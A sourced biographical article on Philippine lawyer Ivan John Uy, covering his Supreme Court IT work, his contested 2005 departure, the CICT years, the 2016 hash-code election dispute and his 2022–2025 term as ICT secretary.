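# The career of Ivan John Uy, Philippine lawyer and ICT secretary from 2022 to 2025

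## Legal training and the Supreme Court's computer office, 1988–2010

Ivan John Enrile Uy is a Philippine lawyer whose public career has been in government computing. He ran the Supreme Court's Management Information Systems Office (MISO), which looks after the courts' computers, until December 2005. President Benigno Aquino III made him chairman of the Commission on Information and Communications Technology (CICT) in 2010. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. later appointed him to head the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT), where he served from June 2022 to March 2025.

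The CICT and the DICT were both part of a long effort to give the country an ICT department. President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo set up the CICT in 2004 through Executive Order 269, as a stopgap until Congress created a department by law. The bills to do so failed in the 14th Congress, according to I-Café Pilipinas' *New chairman of CICT named* (2010), so the commission still depended on an order that a later president could undo. It closed in 2011, and an ICT Office replaced it. Republic Act 10844 created the department in 2016. Under that law, a secretary leads the DICT with three undersecretaries and four assistant secretaries (Valdez, 2019). Uy led the CICT and the DICT, but not the ICT Office that came between them.

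### Education

Uy earned a management degree from the Ateneo de Manila University, majoring in legal management, and then, in 1988, a law degree from the University of the Philippines. Singapore International Cyber Week's *Speaker*, his official biography for the conference, also lists a Hubert Humphrey Fellowship, part of the US government's Fulbright programme, at the University of Minnesota and a course in Chinese law for foreign lawyers at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The World Economic Forum's *Ivan John E. Uy*, a short profile, adds the Academy of American and International Law in Dallas. Neither profile lists a degree in computing, and neither gives dates for the foreign courses, so it is unclear whether he took them while he worked for the court.

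### Running the courts' computers

Uy joined the Supreme Court as a legal researcher in 1989 or a little later. He gave the 1989 date himself in a BusinessWorld interview, which a trade union site reposted as NTUC Phl's *New CICT chief vows to tackle tech reforms* (2010). He recalled that the court's most sophisticated equipment when he arrived was an IBM typewriter. Edu Punay's *Lawyer replaced by Supreme Court joins Noy government* (The Philippine Star, August 2010) cites unspecified records that put his arrival in the early 1990s and his promotion to chief of MISO a few years later. The 1989 date fits better with his 1988 law degree, though Uy was speaking from memory two decades later.

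Uy was the Supreme Court's chief information officer, responsible for its computer systems and technology plans, under Chief Justice Hilario Davide Jr., according to Rappler (2022). Davide became chief justice in November 1998. By March 2005, Uy's formal title was deputy clerk of court and chief of the Management Information Systems Office (MISO).

Uy was a lawyer with no computing degree, and the court's rules called for a lawyer in this job. The Supreme Court of the Philippines' *A.M. No. 06-3-07-SC* (2009), a resolution on qualifications for the post, traces how those rules changed. Under the standards that Davide approved in October 1999, the chief of MISO had to be a member of the bar with at least ten years of supervisory work in career posts at the Supreme Court. The standards required training in management but not in computers. The court began to revise them in March 2006, three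 months after Uy left, and by June it wanted a computer science degree or something comparable, postgraduate units in the subject and seven years of ICT experience. The resolution does not mention Uy or tie the change to him.

His early innovations were basic. The justices got e-mail in 1994, and the court got a website in 1996. He told BusinessWorld that money was short.

Uy described the later e-courts pilot in about 2002 in an interview with Computerworld Philippines, which IT World Canada ran as *Philippine courts go high-tech*. Five regional trial courts, in Makati, Mandaluyong, Marikina, Quezon City and Cebu, received computer-aided transcription machines and a video room. They were also to have websites and a link to the Supreme Court's case-tracking system. Uy said much of the delay in trials came from stenography. One hour of notes took about four hours to transcribe by hand, lawyers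 waited weeks for the result, and judges postponed hearings for months in the meantime. If a stenographer resigned or fell ill, witnesses might have to testify again. With the machines, a transcript could be ready within hours. The Supreme Court already had 12, bought in the mid-1990s for about 500,000 pesos each, and had lent some to the Senate for the impeachment trial of President Joseph Estrada.

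The video room let a child testify to a camera, out of sight of the accused. The link to the Supreme Court would flag overdue cases and let the court check a judge's record before deciding on a promotion. Senator Aquilino Pimentel Jr., not Uy, started the project and supplied the first 10 million pesos from his development fund. Another 10 million was to come from the court's 2002 budget, but the budget department had released only half of that when Uy gave the interview.

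Singapore International Cyber Week's biography of Uy makes a larger claim, that he managed every computerization project in the judiciary and introduced systems that significantly reduced corruption and inefficiency throughout it. The biography gives no figures for this, and the courts' later history makes the claim hard to accept as written. *Automating the judiciary*, an Inquirer column by the retired Chief Justice Artemio Panganiban, describes the case-management projects of the Davide years as pilots, one in Pasay City with American aid and another in Metro Manila with Canadian aid. Years later, under Chief Justice Maria Lourdes Sereno, the court was launching another pilot to automate the trial courts.

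Credit for the e-library, which Uy counted among the things he had brought in, also has to be shared. The Supreme Court of the Philippines' short history of the project, *The Supreme Court E-Library*, traces it to Justice Antonio Carpio, who volunteered in April 2004 to chair the library committee. Panganiban's column also credits Carpio with the idea. A CD of decisions going back to 1996 came out that October, and the online version followed on 19 November. MISO collaborates with the library's technical staff on the site, so it is quite possible that Carpio conceived the library and Uy's office helped to build it, but neither account describes Uy's own role. The e-library was at first open only to selected judiciary officials and lawyers, and the public could not use it until March 2019, according to the Supreme Court of the Philippines' *Supreme Court Spokesperson Atty. Hosaka Named New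 GCG Commissioner*.

Some of Uy's work was more routine. In *Re*, a ruling on a court secretary who had failed to clock in or out on 34 days, Chief Justice Panganiban (2006) relied on a memorandum that Uy wrote in March 2005. The secretary blamed the time recorder. Uy answered that it could miss a swipe if someone swiped the card badly, if two people swiped at once on linked machines, or if the power failed, though backup batteries kept it running for up to ten hours. He knew of no case in which the machine had accepted a card and then lost the entry. The secretary objected that Uy was reusing his comments on an incident in March 2001 and that the equipment had aged since then. The court sided with Uy, noting that the machine had recorded other employees' attendance accurately, and found the secretary dishonest.

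Uy used his legal training most plainly after Congress passed the E-Commerce Act, Republic Act 8792, in 2000. Midas Marquez, the court's spokesman in 2010, told Punay that Uy had led the court's effort to help lawyers understand the technical provisions of the rules and guidelines under the act. The Supreme Court of the Philippines' *Rules on Electronic Evidence* (2001), which took effect on 1 August 2001, made electronic documents admissible under much the same conditions as paper ones. A printout counts as an original if someone shows that it reflects the data accurately, and whoever offers a private electronic document must prove that it is authentic. A committee drafted the rules, but the published text does not list its members. There is no evidence that Uy was one of them, and his official biography does not list him as one.

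### The departure in December 2005

Uy left the court in December 2005. The two accounts of his exit agree on the month and on little else.

The hostile account comes from a Supreme Court official who spoke anonymously to Punay in 2010, just after Aquino had appointed Uy to the CICT. The official said the court had asked Uy to leave because of "inefficiency and several anomalies". According to the official, Carpio became head of the court's computerization committee, introduced reforms and learned of questionable deals in MISO. A former MISO official who had lost his job after a conflict with Uy disclosed them. The Supreme Court official said Carpio made discreet inquiries, then called Uy to his office and told him to resign by the end of December or face charges, including one of "anomalous procurement of computers". The official also stressed that the committee had never formally investigated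 Uy. Marquez declined to comment until he had reviewed the court's records.

This is thin evidence, from one anonymous person speaking nearly five years later about a complaint that began with a dismissed colleague. Some of the details are also shaky. The article gives Carpio's deadline as December 2009, presumably a slip for 2005. More importantly, Carpio may not have headed the committee when the official said he did. According to the Supreme Court of the Philippines' *Memorandum Order No. 14-2006* (2006), Panganiban had chaired the computerization committee while he was an associate justice, and Carpio had chaired the library committee. Panganiban became chief justice only on 20 December 2005. The court's history of the e-library says Carpio chaired a merged committee but doesn't date the merger. He could still have looked into MISO whatever his title.

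The official also did not identify the computers. The Supreme Court of the Philippines (2001) described how the court bought 1,500 computers in one large order. A bids committee ran the tender, and the full court awarded the contract, worth 98 million pesos. MISO assessed whether the software offered met the specifications, and its staff were to help inspect the machines before delivery. No source connects this order with the allegations against Uy, but the process suggests that other people besides him would probably have handled a questionable purchase, if there was one.

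The allegations against Uy continued after he joined Aquino's government. In January 2011, Aquino described the matter as "not yet settled", according to The Philippine Star's *Bribery issue vs CICT head not yet settled*, which also reported that an investigation was still incomplete. The article repeated the 2010 claims and mentioned an accusation of bribery but did not describe a bribe.

Uy gave his side under oath on 6 December 2022 before the Commission on Appointments, the body of senators and representatives considering him for the DICT. The Senate of the Philippines' *Transcript of Interpellation Senator Risa Hontiveros during the Commission on Appointments hearing* (2022) records the exchange. Hontiveros put two versions to him, one in which he had resigned over anomalies that Carpio discovered and another in which Davide himself had made him resign after an investigation. She noted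 that Uy had called the report a demolition job by people his reforms had hurt.

Uy replied that his departure had not been abrupt. He said Davide had asked him to stay on for the sake of judicial reform, and had known from the start of his own term as chief justice that Uy would leave when it ended. According to Uy, he submitted his resignation about six months before Davide retired, and Davide moved the date to his own last day in office. Uy said he resigned because of his pay, which he put at 334,000 pesos a year before deductions. He offered as proof of his good standing a commendation for his services to the court, signed by both the outgoing and the incoming chief justice, which he called a rare document.

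The commission's secretary then read aloud the certificate, which is dated 20 December 2005 and praises Uy's professionalism at an international conference on judicial reform held in Makati that November. Hontiveros pointed out that it concerned the conference and not his service as a whole, and that Panganiban had signed it as the conference's chairperson. She added that a commendation is not a clearance, the document a departing official obtains to show that he has no outstanding obligations to the agency. Uy did not recall obtaining a clearance and said that the process takes a while. Hontiveros replied that it perhaps does not take 17 years. Her office had contacted the court's administrators during the hearing but had received no reply by the time she finished her questions. She asked Uy to submit a copy of any clearance, according to the Senate of the Philippines' *Abrupt resignation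 at SC?* (2022). The commission approved his appointment the next day, and Newsbytes.PH's report of the vote did not mention a clearance.

The certificate gives Uy some support, but less than he suggested. It is dated the day that, according to the Supreme Court of the Philippines' *Chief Justice Artemio V. Panganiban*, Panganiban took over as chief justice. That date fits Uy's claim that he stayed until Davide's last day, but it fits an ultimatum expiring at the end of December equally well. Two chief justices might have hesitated to commend a man whom the court was forcing out for corruption, but thanking him for his work at a conference committed them to very little.

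The allegation of wrongdoing remains unproved. Neither the 2010 report nor the questions in 2022 produced a charge, a contract or a named witness. Uy's account is also undocumented. A resignation letter from mid-2005 would largely settle the matter, but he did not produce one at the hearing. His failure to remember a clearance does not establish that he never had one, or that the court had a reason to withhold it.

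### Teaching and consultancy

Much less is known about the four and a half years between the court and the CICT. Uy had taught commercial law at the University of the Philippines College of Law, where he had been a student, but Punay gives no dates, so the teaching may overlap with his time at the court. He had also headed the CIO Forum Foundation, an affiliate of a group of chief information officers in government agencies. Rappler later reported his expertise in computer forensics, cybercrime and electronic evidence, citing the CIO Forum, so the claim comes from colleagues more than from an independent assessor.

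His official biography lists consultancies for the Bureau of Customs, the Bureau of Immigration and the Senate, again without dates. The Manila Times (2022) credits him with helping the Commission on Elections switch to automated voting in 2010 but does not specify his role.

There is even less evidence of Uy's private work. In May 2022 Marcos's incoming press secretary, Trixie Cruz-Angeles, described him as an international commercial arbitrator in information technology disputes, which companies appoint an arbitrator to decide outside the courts. ABS-CBN News' *Marcos picks PNoy's ex-Cabinet member as next DICT chief*, which carried the remark, names no case or arbitration centre. It also identifies him as corporate secretary of the Philippine Chamber of Commerce and Industry at the time. None of these profiles names a law firm or a client from the years before 2010, though a lawyer who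 left the government because of low pay would presumably have looked for paying clients.

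## Chairman of the ICT commission and adviser on election technology, 2010–2022

### A late appointment

Uy returned to government in late July 2010, almost a month after President Aquino had announced much of his cabinet. Aquino had sounded undecided in early interviews about what to do with the CICT, and there were reports that the new government might scrap it. Monchito Ibrahim, a commissioner from Arroyo's government, ran the commission as caretaker until Aquino chose Uy, according to I-Café Pilipinas.

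Maricel Estavillo, who interviewed Uy for BusinessWorld in the article that NTUC Phl reposted, wrote that there had been other names for the post and called him "an unpopular candidate". She did not name the others or say who objected to him. She also wrote that his appointment had ruled out abolition of the commission, but this proved wrong within a year. Uy told her that the commission's situation had made the job hard to accept, but that he believed in Aquino's dedication to good governance.

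### Plans, money and staff

Uy wanted the government to have a single chief information officer to coordinate technology policy and set standards across the public sector. He made the case at a breakfast forum with technology companies, according to The Philippine Star's *CICT head backs appointment of government CIO for implementation of e-governance*. His main example was local governments. He said nobody had guided them in writing software specifications, and that each new local leader had to start from nothing because the people who had installed the old system took everything with them. Company representatives added that local governments followed no common standards, that foreign donors or the winning supplier chose the technology, and that the resulting systems could not exchange data.

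Uy said common standards would not be enough, because a local government that had signed a non-disclosure agreement or did not own its data might not be free to share the data even with the national government. The companies agreed to form a committee to recommend policy on compatible systems and government procurement rules. Microsoft, Oracle and Hewlett-Packard were to have seats on it, so some of the advice would have come from companies with products to sell. Uy would not tell the newspaper whether Aquino supported a full ICT department.

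Uy also told Estavillo that he wanted the Philippine Postal Corporation, with about 17,000 employees, to retrain its workers and compete with FedEx and UPS for parcels from online shopping. He said its bank could handle remittances from Filipinos working abroad, as Western Union did. The commission was also developing e-Bayad, a shared platform for paying any government agency online. For the outsourcing industry, which does office work and customer service for foreign companies, Uy proposed retraining jobless nursing graduates as medical transcriptionists.

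He was also willing to reconsider projects from the Arroyo years, including the national broadband network, which had collapsed amid controversy over a $329 million contract with the Chinese company ZTE. He asked why the government should refuse an equivalent network if it could get one for, say, $20 million, but he did not announce a new project.

The commission had little money for any of this, though published budget figures differ widely. Estavillo put its budget at about 23 million pesos a year, with 80% going to payroll, which would have left less than 5 million for everything else. Its 2009 budget was 113.4 million pesos, almost five times as much. The two figures may cover different things, such as the chairman's office and the whole commission, or one may be a mistake. The larger figure is probably the better guide to the commission's size, but it predates Uy. Both are much smaller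 than the postal corporation's budget, which Uy put at about 1 billion pesos.

Uy was also short of colleagues, as Aquino did not appoint any of the four commissioners meant to serve with him until June 2011, according to GMA News' *Aquino names new CICT commissioner*. Two of Arroyo's appointees, Ibrahim and Francisco Perez, stayed on in the meantime without the power to sign official papers. Other departments were also taking over the commission's work. *CICT NOW UNDER DOST* (2011), a Manila Times story reposted by Philippine Headline News Online, reported that the Department of Science and Technology (DOST) had taken the lead on several ICT issues under Aquino. Reports on the commission's closure do not mention a working payment platform or an overhauled postal service, so those plans probably did not get far.

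### The Philippine Digital Strategy

The five-year plan was Uy's main completed project. In August 2010 he described it as a road map for 2011 to 2015. By 5 October the government was consulting public and private groups on a "Philippine Digital Strategy" for 2011 to 2016, according to the Philippine policy statement published by the ITU (2010), the United Nations' telecommunications agency. Canada's aid agency was the commission's main partner in developing the strategy, through a project on electronic government, according to The Philippine Star's *Phl Digital Strategy launched at ICT Summit* (2011).

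The strategy's stated vision was a society with reliable, affordable and secure access to information for everyone. Government would become more accountable and put services online, and the state and private companies would build a knowledge economy in partnership. At the launch, Uy said the plan addressed low awareness of what ICT could do, both in government and among the public. He argued that electronic government reduces opportunities for corruption almost immediately by making transactions more transparent. He also wanted "digital inclusion", meaning that every Filipino would have access to the technology and the skills to use it.

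Uy oversaw the drafting of the Philippine digital strategy in 2010 and 2011 and lost his post within days of its launch. The DOST and its new ICT Office carried out the plan, according to OpenGov Asia, a publication on government technology. The dates in the plan's title have made Uy's role easy to misread. When Marcos's incoming press secretary introduced him in May 2022, she said he "oversaw the formulation of the Philippine digital strategy from 2011 to ...", ABS-CBN News reported, but those are the years the plan covered.

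### The end of the commission

On 21 June 2011 Aquino appointed Oliver Chato, reportedly a software developer and the son of a congresswoman, as a commissioner of the CICT. Two days later he signed Executive Order 47 to close the agency, which abolished both Chato's post and Uy's. Uy launched the digital strategy, a five-year plan for the agency, on 29 June, and the palace released the order the next day. The order was to take effect only when a newspaper published it, so Uy was presumably still chairman in law at the launch.

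Uy may not have known that Aquino had signed the order, but he had reason to expect it. Early in 2011 he had told the news site Newsbytes.ph that he had an inkling he was on his way out. Lito Averia, a computer security specialist who had worked closely with Uy at the Supreme Court, said Uy had known for several months that abolition was coming, according to GMA News' *Aquino dissolves ICT commission*. The commission had already been planning a June launch, so the launch was not necessarily a last attempt to save the commission. Uy did not protest publicly. "We would have to study the executive order first," he told GMA News.

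The order turned the commission into the Information and Communications Technology Office, under an executive director who reported to the science secretary and held the rank of undersecretary, whereas the commission's chairman had held cabinet rank. The National Computer Center and the Telecommunications Office also moved to the DOST, while the postal corporation and the telecommunications regulator stayed under the Office of the President. In Malacañan Palace's *Executive Order No. 47*, Aquino argued that the outsourcing industry could last only if the country also innovated, and that ICT belonged in the DOST because that department was in charge of research. The DOST (2011) promised a "leaner, meaner" office that would end duplicated projects.

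Cost was a second argument, but officials had used it mainly against creating a full department. Herminio Coloma, the presidential communications secretary, had said earlier that the government could not afford the extra administration and that the CICT was enough for now. His argument explains why Aquino did not promote the commission to a department, but not why he demoted it. The government gave no estimate of what the demotion would save.

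The outsourcing associations complained that nobody had consulted them. The Business Processing Association of the Philippines was also surprised that Aquino had not kept Uy as head of the new office, calling him "very effective as an advocate", according to GMA News' *IT-BPO firms on CICT abolition*. GMA News also reported speculation that 800,000 jobs could be lost. The National ICT Confederation of the Philippines asked the palace to reconsider abolishing the commission and predicted that the digital strategy's targets would be hard to meet without it, according to the Inquirer's *IT firms ask Palace to reconsider CICT abolition*.

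Senator Edgardo Angara, who chaired the Senate science committee and had refiled a bill for an ICT department, called the order "an ironic move" that sent the industry the wrong signal. He argued in a press release from the Senate of the Philippines (2011) that Aquino was moving away from creating a department. He said that only Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste in Southeast Asia also lacked one. But Damian Mapa, a former commissioner, thought the change was little more than a new name, and that an office inside a regular department might be easier to turn into a department later. Congress created the DICT five years later.

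None of these reports explains why Aquino let Uy go. In January Aquino had called the allegations about Uy's years at the Supreme Court unsettled, which may have counted against Uy. But the new job was also a rank lower, and Uy might not have wanted it.

### Did the Philippines overtake India?

According to Uy's official biography, the Philippines overtook India in call centres during his term. The industry was growing fast. A commission release posted by the marketing firm TeamAsia put outsourcing employment at more than 525,000 in December 2010, with about 79,000 new jobs. The release described this as growth of about 24%, but adding 79,000 jobs to reach 525,000 is growth of about 18%. The figures also cover the whole outsourcing industry, not just call centres, and the release includes no figure for India.

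The Philippines may well have passed India in those months, but it is hard to give Uy much of the credit, because by December 2010 he had been chairman for only five months. The commission attributed part of the growth to its Next Wave Cities programme, which steered outsourcing companies to places such as Davao and Iloilo, and it had been promoting that programme for several years. The industry's praise for Uy's advocacy is better evidence of what he did.

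### Automated elections

A 2007 law, Republic Act 9369, made the CICT chairman head of the advisory council to the Commission on Elections (Comelec). The council had nine members from government, universities, the technology industry and civil society, and advised Comelec on voting technology, according to NDI's *Decision Making in the Philippines* (2013). Ray Anthony Roxas-Chua III was CICT chairman when the country held its first nationwide automated election in May 2010, and Uy took over more than two months later. Uy could have helped Comelec with that election in some other capacity, as The Manila Times later suggested, but not as head of the council.

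In January 2011, in its one notable recommendation during Uy's term, the council advised Comelec to use optical scanners in the August elections in the Autonomous Region in Muslim Mindanao, according to Crisostomo's *PCOS use urged for ARMM polls* (2011). The scanners read marked paper ballots and count them at the polling place. Comelec decided on 1 February to buy and reuse the machines from 2010. CenPEG, a policy group that campaigned against the machines, called them "fatally-flawed" in *NEVER AGAIN TO SMARTMATIC's PCOS MACHINES*. Uy presumably chaired the council when it made the recommendation, but his view of the machines is not on record. By January 2012 Louis Casambre, the head of the new ICT Office, was chairing the council and announcing its advice for the 2013 election, according to CenPEG's *OMR technology for 2013 proposed by Comelec advisory council* (2012).

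### The hash code dispute of 2016

Uy's best-known part in an election was in a May 2016 dispute over the transparency server, when he was a lawyer for the United Nationalist Alliance, the opposition party led by Jejomar Binay. The server was one of three that received results from the vote-counting machines, and news organisations, election watchdogs and political parties could use its data for their own quick counts. Official results came from separate boards of canvassers, and only Congress could make the official count for vice-president, as Rappler explained at the time.

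The server sent out results in files, each with a hash, which is a string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. The same contents always produce the same hash, and changing even one character produces a different one. Anyone who receives a file can recalculate the hash and compare it with the one attached. If they differ, either the file has changed or somebody attached the wrong hash. As Inquirer's *#Hashcode* argued, a mismatch is a reason to investigate but does not prove fraud.

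At about 7:30 pm on election day, 9 May, a member of Rappler's technical staff noticed question marks in place of the letter ñ in candidates' names and told Comelec's technicians. Marlon Garcia of Smartmatic, which supplied the voting system, then corrected the script that generated the results files. Replacing each question mark with an ñ changed the files' correct hash, but nobody generated the new hash, and the server kept sending the old one with the corrected files. Rappler reconstructed the sequence from a briefing that Comelec and Smartmatic gave three days later.

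Uy's team noticed the mismatch while checking the hashes. The mismatch lasted until 8 am on 10 May, when the technicians produced a new hash after a report to Comelec. Comelec and Smartmatic did not dispute that the script had changed. Uy called the fix a "breach of the integrity of the electoral process", according to Rappler (2022). A lawyer for Ferdinand Marcos Jr., then a candidate for vice-president, went further and claimed that Marcos's lead over Leni Robredo had begun to shrink in a distinctive pattern after the change, but Uy's reported remarks do not include that claim.

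Comelec's chairman, Andres Bautista, denied any cheating and called the change "cosmetic". Smartmatic's project director, Elie Moreno, said nobody had touched the software in the vote-counting machines or the official canvassing system. Bautista also offered data to anyone who wanted to check. In *Comelec denies cheating in hash code change*, Imperial (2016) reported that people could check the totals by comparing election returns from individual precincts with the figures on the server. This was a good answer to the charge that somebody had altered votes, since the comparison should have revealed a hidden change to the totals.

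It was a weaker answer to Uy. Smartmatic had changed part of a live election system without Comelec's formal approval. Christian Robert Lim, the commissioner in charge of the automated election, admitted "lapses" and said Smartmatic should have told both him and the parties beforehand. He would have left the question marks alone if anyone had asked him. Comelec's technician, Rouie Peñalba, said he had not ordered the change and had no authority to do so. Smartmatic said that, as a safeguard, it and Comelec each held half of the server password, so neither could make changes alone. That would have stopped Smartmatic from acting in secret, but evidently nobody sought Lim's permission.

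Accounts also differ on when the parties learned of the correction. Rappler reported that technicians told everyone in the server room that it would appear in the next batch, and that nobody objected. Imperial reported that the parties learned of it afterwards. Rappler's own employee had prompted the correction, so its account was not entirely independent. On 20 May Jonathan dela Cruz, a congressman allied with Marcos, filed a complaint with Comelec against Garcia, Peñalba and two others at Smartmatic, according to the Senate of the Philippines' *Smartmatic IT Personnel Responsible for Script Change, 3 Others Charged Before Comelec* (2016). The complaint accused Garcia of introducing the script without proper authorization.

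Uy was right that there had been a breach of procedure, but the phrase "integrity of the electoral process" overstated its seriousness. The server had no part in the official count, and there was no evidence that the correction had changed any votes.

### Reviewing code for the Senate

Uy later reviewed the source code of election software for the Senate side of the congressional committee that oversees automated elections. He did this for the 2019 and 2022 elections, first when Senator Aquilino Pimentel III chaired the Senate panel and then under Senator Imee Marcos, the sister of Ferdinand Marcos Jr.

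It is unclear how much such a review could find. Danilo Arao of the watchdog group Kontra Daya told a House hearing that reviewers saw only printed excerpts of the code and could not test it, according to ABS-CBN News' *Smartmatic system not hacked after Imee Marcos claim*. Uy was one of more than 60 reviewers in 2022, a figure reported in Rappler's *NAMFREL, PPCRV debunk myths of electoral fraud in 2022 polls* (2022). His findings are not public, apart from one warning that reached the press through someone else.

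On 22 April 2022, less than three weeks before the election, Senate President Vicente Sotto III told reporters that Uy was "really worried" about how the machines would transmit votes. Smartmatic, which supplied the machines, had also won the transmission contract, and the system was moving from 3G to 4G mobile networks. Sotto said that after the change officials could no longer trace a transmission to a particular machine, as they could in earlier elections, so an outside machine might send in false results. The Philippine Star's *Sotto warns vs poll result tampering* (2022) reported that the tracing had relied on IP addresses, which identify devices on a network. Asked whether fraud would now be possible, Sotto said it would be very easy, according to Bordey's *Sotto seeks inquiry on alleged ‘untraceable’ vote transmission from VCMs*.

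Sotto, then running for vice-president, called for a congressional inquiry. He said Uy had already raised the matter with Comelec, which had promised to consult the DICT. Commissioner George Garcia said Comelec was waiting for an explanation from its own technical department, according to the Inquirer's *Sotto seeks inquiry into feared transmission of votes from 'untraceable' sources* (2022).

A week later Rappler published a fact check with a headline calling the claim untrue, and CIMPLE Explorer (2022), a database of fact checks, lists the verdict as "not credible". The claim looks wrong as Sotto told it, because devices on 4G networks also have IP addresses and the upgrade would not by itself make a machine untraceable. Uy might have had a narrower point about how Smartmatic had set up the new connections or what records Comelec would be able to see. But the warning is known only through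 Sotto, a politician repeating technical advice during a campaign, so it would be unfair to hold Uy to every word of it.

When the Commission on Appointments asked Uy about voting systems that December, he said he preferred a hybrid in which people would count ballots by hand in each precinct and machines would transmit the totals, according to the Senate of the Philippines' *Marcos favors hybrid election system* (2022). A hand count would let observers watch the tally, but it would not have removed the worry about transmission that Sotto attributed to Uy.

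### The chamber of commerce

Uy was corporate secretary of the Philippine Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a national business association. The post may not have involved technology, since a corporate secretary typically keeps a board's minutes and official records, which is common work for a lawyer. It is not clear when he took the post or whether he had any part in the chamber's positions on technology.

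## Appointment as ICT secretary, connectivity and online services, 2022–2025

### Nomination and confirmation

Marcos's team announced on 30 May 2022 that Uy would head the DICT. Domingo (2022) reported in *Marcos picks PNoy's ex-Cabinet member Ivan Uy as next DICT chief* that the last permanent secretary, former senator Gregorio Honasan, had stepped down after announcing a plan to return to the Senate. Uy's term began with the new government on 30 June, although The Manila Times gave his first day as 1 July.

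He set out his priorities in *Keeping Filipinos connected DICT head's top mission*, an interview with Cueto in that newspaper. He planned to give every rural area access to telecommunications and to move government transactions online, where people could complete them at night and on holidays. He expected online transactions to cut corruption at agencies such as the Bureau of Customs, because people would deal with fewer officials who could demand a bribe. He had made much the same argument when he launched the digital strategy in 2011. He also said connectivity mattered for learning, but he did not describe a plan to teach digital skills in schools.

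A Philippine cabinet secretary can start work before the Commission on Appointments votes. Valente (2022), in *Marcos reappoints DICT chief*, explained that Uy's appointment lapsed because the commission had not acted on it when Congress adjourned around the end of September. Filipinos call this being bypassed. It is not a rejection, and the president may appoint the same person again. Marcos reappointed 11 cabinet members whom the commission had bypassed for "lack of material time", according to the Daily Tribune. Uy's new appointment was ad interim, so he could keep working while he waited for a vote. He took his oath on 6 October, a day after the others, because he had been in Romania for an ITU conference. ABS-CBN News credited him with leading the country's successful bid for a seat on the ITU's council.

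The commission's ICT committee endorsed him on 6 December, after Senator Hontiveros questioned him about his departure from the Supreme Court, according to the Inquirer's *DICT chief Uy hurdles CA panel confirmation* (2022). The full commission confirmed him on 7 December, and the Inquirer's *CA confirms appointments of 3 Cabinet officials* reported no objections from members. According to the Senate of the Philippines' *CA Approves DICT, DOE, DOST Heads and 60 DFA Ambassadors and Officials* (2022), Senate President Juan Miguel Zubiri, who headed the commission, cited Uy's experience at the CICT.

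### Free public Wi-Fi

President Rodrigo Duterte ordered the free Wi-Fi programme in 2016, and Congress put it into law the next year. The DICT pays telecommunications companies to install access points in places such as parks, schools and hospitals and to keep them connected. A site stops working if its internet contract is not renewed. Part of the money, 2.5 billion pesos in the 2024 budget, comes from fees companies pay to use the radio spectrum, according to the Department of Budget and Management.

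Many contracts had lapsed by the time Uy arrived. He told a House hearing in 2023 that the department once had about 11,000 sites, but that only 3,900 were active in July 2022 because his predecessors had not arranged renewals in 2021, ABS-CBN News reported. State auditors broadly support his account. They counted 2,890 working sites at the end of 2021 against a target of 15,169, and found that the department had no adequate means of keeping existing sites running, according to Ayalin's *COA flags DICT over 'low implementation' of free Wi-Fi program*.

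The programme then grew quickly. Uy told the House that by June 2024 it had 13,462 access points and more than 10 million users (Crisostomo, 2024, *2025 free WiFi budget only good for 5 months*). The DICT said that by March 2025 the programme had more than 16,000 active sites, its widest reach since the 2017 law (Manila Bulletin, *DICT confirms Uy’s resignation, assures public of continued services*).

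But it is unclear what the DICT was counting. Another report from about the time Uy left, the Inquirer's *DICT will overhaul its free Wi-Fi program to reduce costs*, put the programme at just over 7,000 locations. The most likely explanation is that the larger figure counts access points and that many locations have two or more. When the DICT and the United Nations Development Programme launched 900 access points in September 2024, they said these covered 450 locations, according to UNDP (2024). If the auditors' 2,890 sites in 2021 were locations, the programme still grew substantially, but by about two and a half times rather than more than fivefold.

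In the summer of 2024 about 2,600 of the free Wi-Fi sites, a fifth of the total, went offline because the DICT could not pay the contractors. Uy said he had been asking the Department of Budget and Management for the money since December, and warned that expired contracts would have to go out to bidding again, which could keep sites down for at least 60 days. An Inquirer editorial, *Free Wi-Fi a matter of prioritization* (2024), supported him. On 22 August the budget department announced another 3.681 billion pesos in *Pangandaman approves P3.681 billion to continue nationwide free Wi-Fi program* (2024), and said it expected the DICT to finish committing its original 2.5 billion that month. The DICT had evidently not committed all its existing money when the sites went down, so the delay may not have been entirely the budget department's fault.

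Uy then warned the House that the 2.5 billion pesos proposed for 2025 would last only five months. His estimate was about right, since the programme cost 6.5 billion a year, or roughly 930,000 pesos for each of the 7,000 locations. Jeffrey Ian Dy, one of Uy's undersecretaries, thought this was too much. A satellite company had offered to connect 10,000 schools for 1.5 billion a year, or 150,000 pesos each, if the government signed for ten years. The two services may not be equivalent, but a ten-year contract would at least have avoided the rush to renew every year.

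There is little independent evidence on how well the sites worked. The DICT opened its monitoring dashboard, which shows whether each site is up, to the public in September 2026, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT opens Free Wi-Fi monitoring dashboard amid ‘ghost Internet’ probe* (2026). That November, the department formed a task force to investigate reports that some connectivity projects declared operational did not exist or did not work. The Ombudsman, who investigates official misconduct, had already begun an inquiry. The DICT did not list the projects or estimate the sums involved, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT opens probe on missing, inactive connectivity sites* (2026), so it is unclear whether any of the projects date from Uy's term.

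### Budget use and audits

Uy's department had trouble spending its budget. By 25 August 2023 it had paid out about 814 million of the 14.47 billion pesos available to it, or 6%, according to GMA News' *DICT says its budget disbursement for 2023 at 6%* (2023). It had committed 3.1 billion to contracts and other obligations.

Undersecretary Heherson Asiddao argued that spending should be compared with the cash the budget department had released, of which the DICT had spent 99% in the first quarter. Representative Stella Quimbo replied that every other agency reported its spending against its full allotment, and Asiddao conceded the point. He had offered a better defence in the earlier hearing, where he said that the previous management had used only 19% of its funds by the middle of 2022. State auditors had criticised the department's underspending well before Uy arrived, according to the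 Inquirer's *COA flags DICT for ‘very low fund utilization rate’*. But by August 2023 Uy had been in charge for more than a year. Even if Asiddao's 19% referred to commitments rather than payments, the comparable figure under Uy was about 21%, measured two months later in the year.

While Uy was secretary, the Commission on Audit asked the DICT to account for more than 2.6 billion pesos it had transferred, before his appointment, to a state trading company that bought goods on its behalf. The transfers were at least five years old, and some were eleven or more. The auditors could not tell what many of them had been for, according to Manila Bulletin (2023).

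Other audit findings cover part of Uy's term. The DICT had failed to submit year-end financial statements for three years in a row, and its accounting division ignored several reminders, according to Manila Bulletin's *COA recommends sanctions vs DICT officials for delay, non-submission of financial statements* (2023). As a result, the auditors could not determine whether the 2022 accounts were complete or accurate, and they recommended suspending the salaries of those responsible. The 2022 statement was due in February 2023, more than seven months after Uy became secretary.

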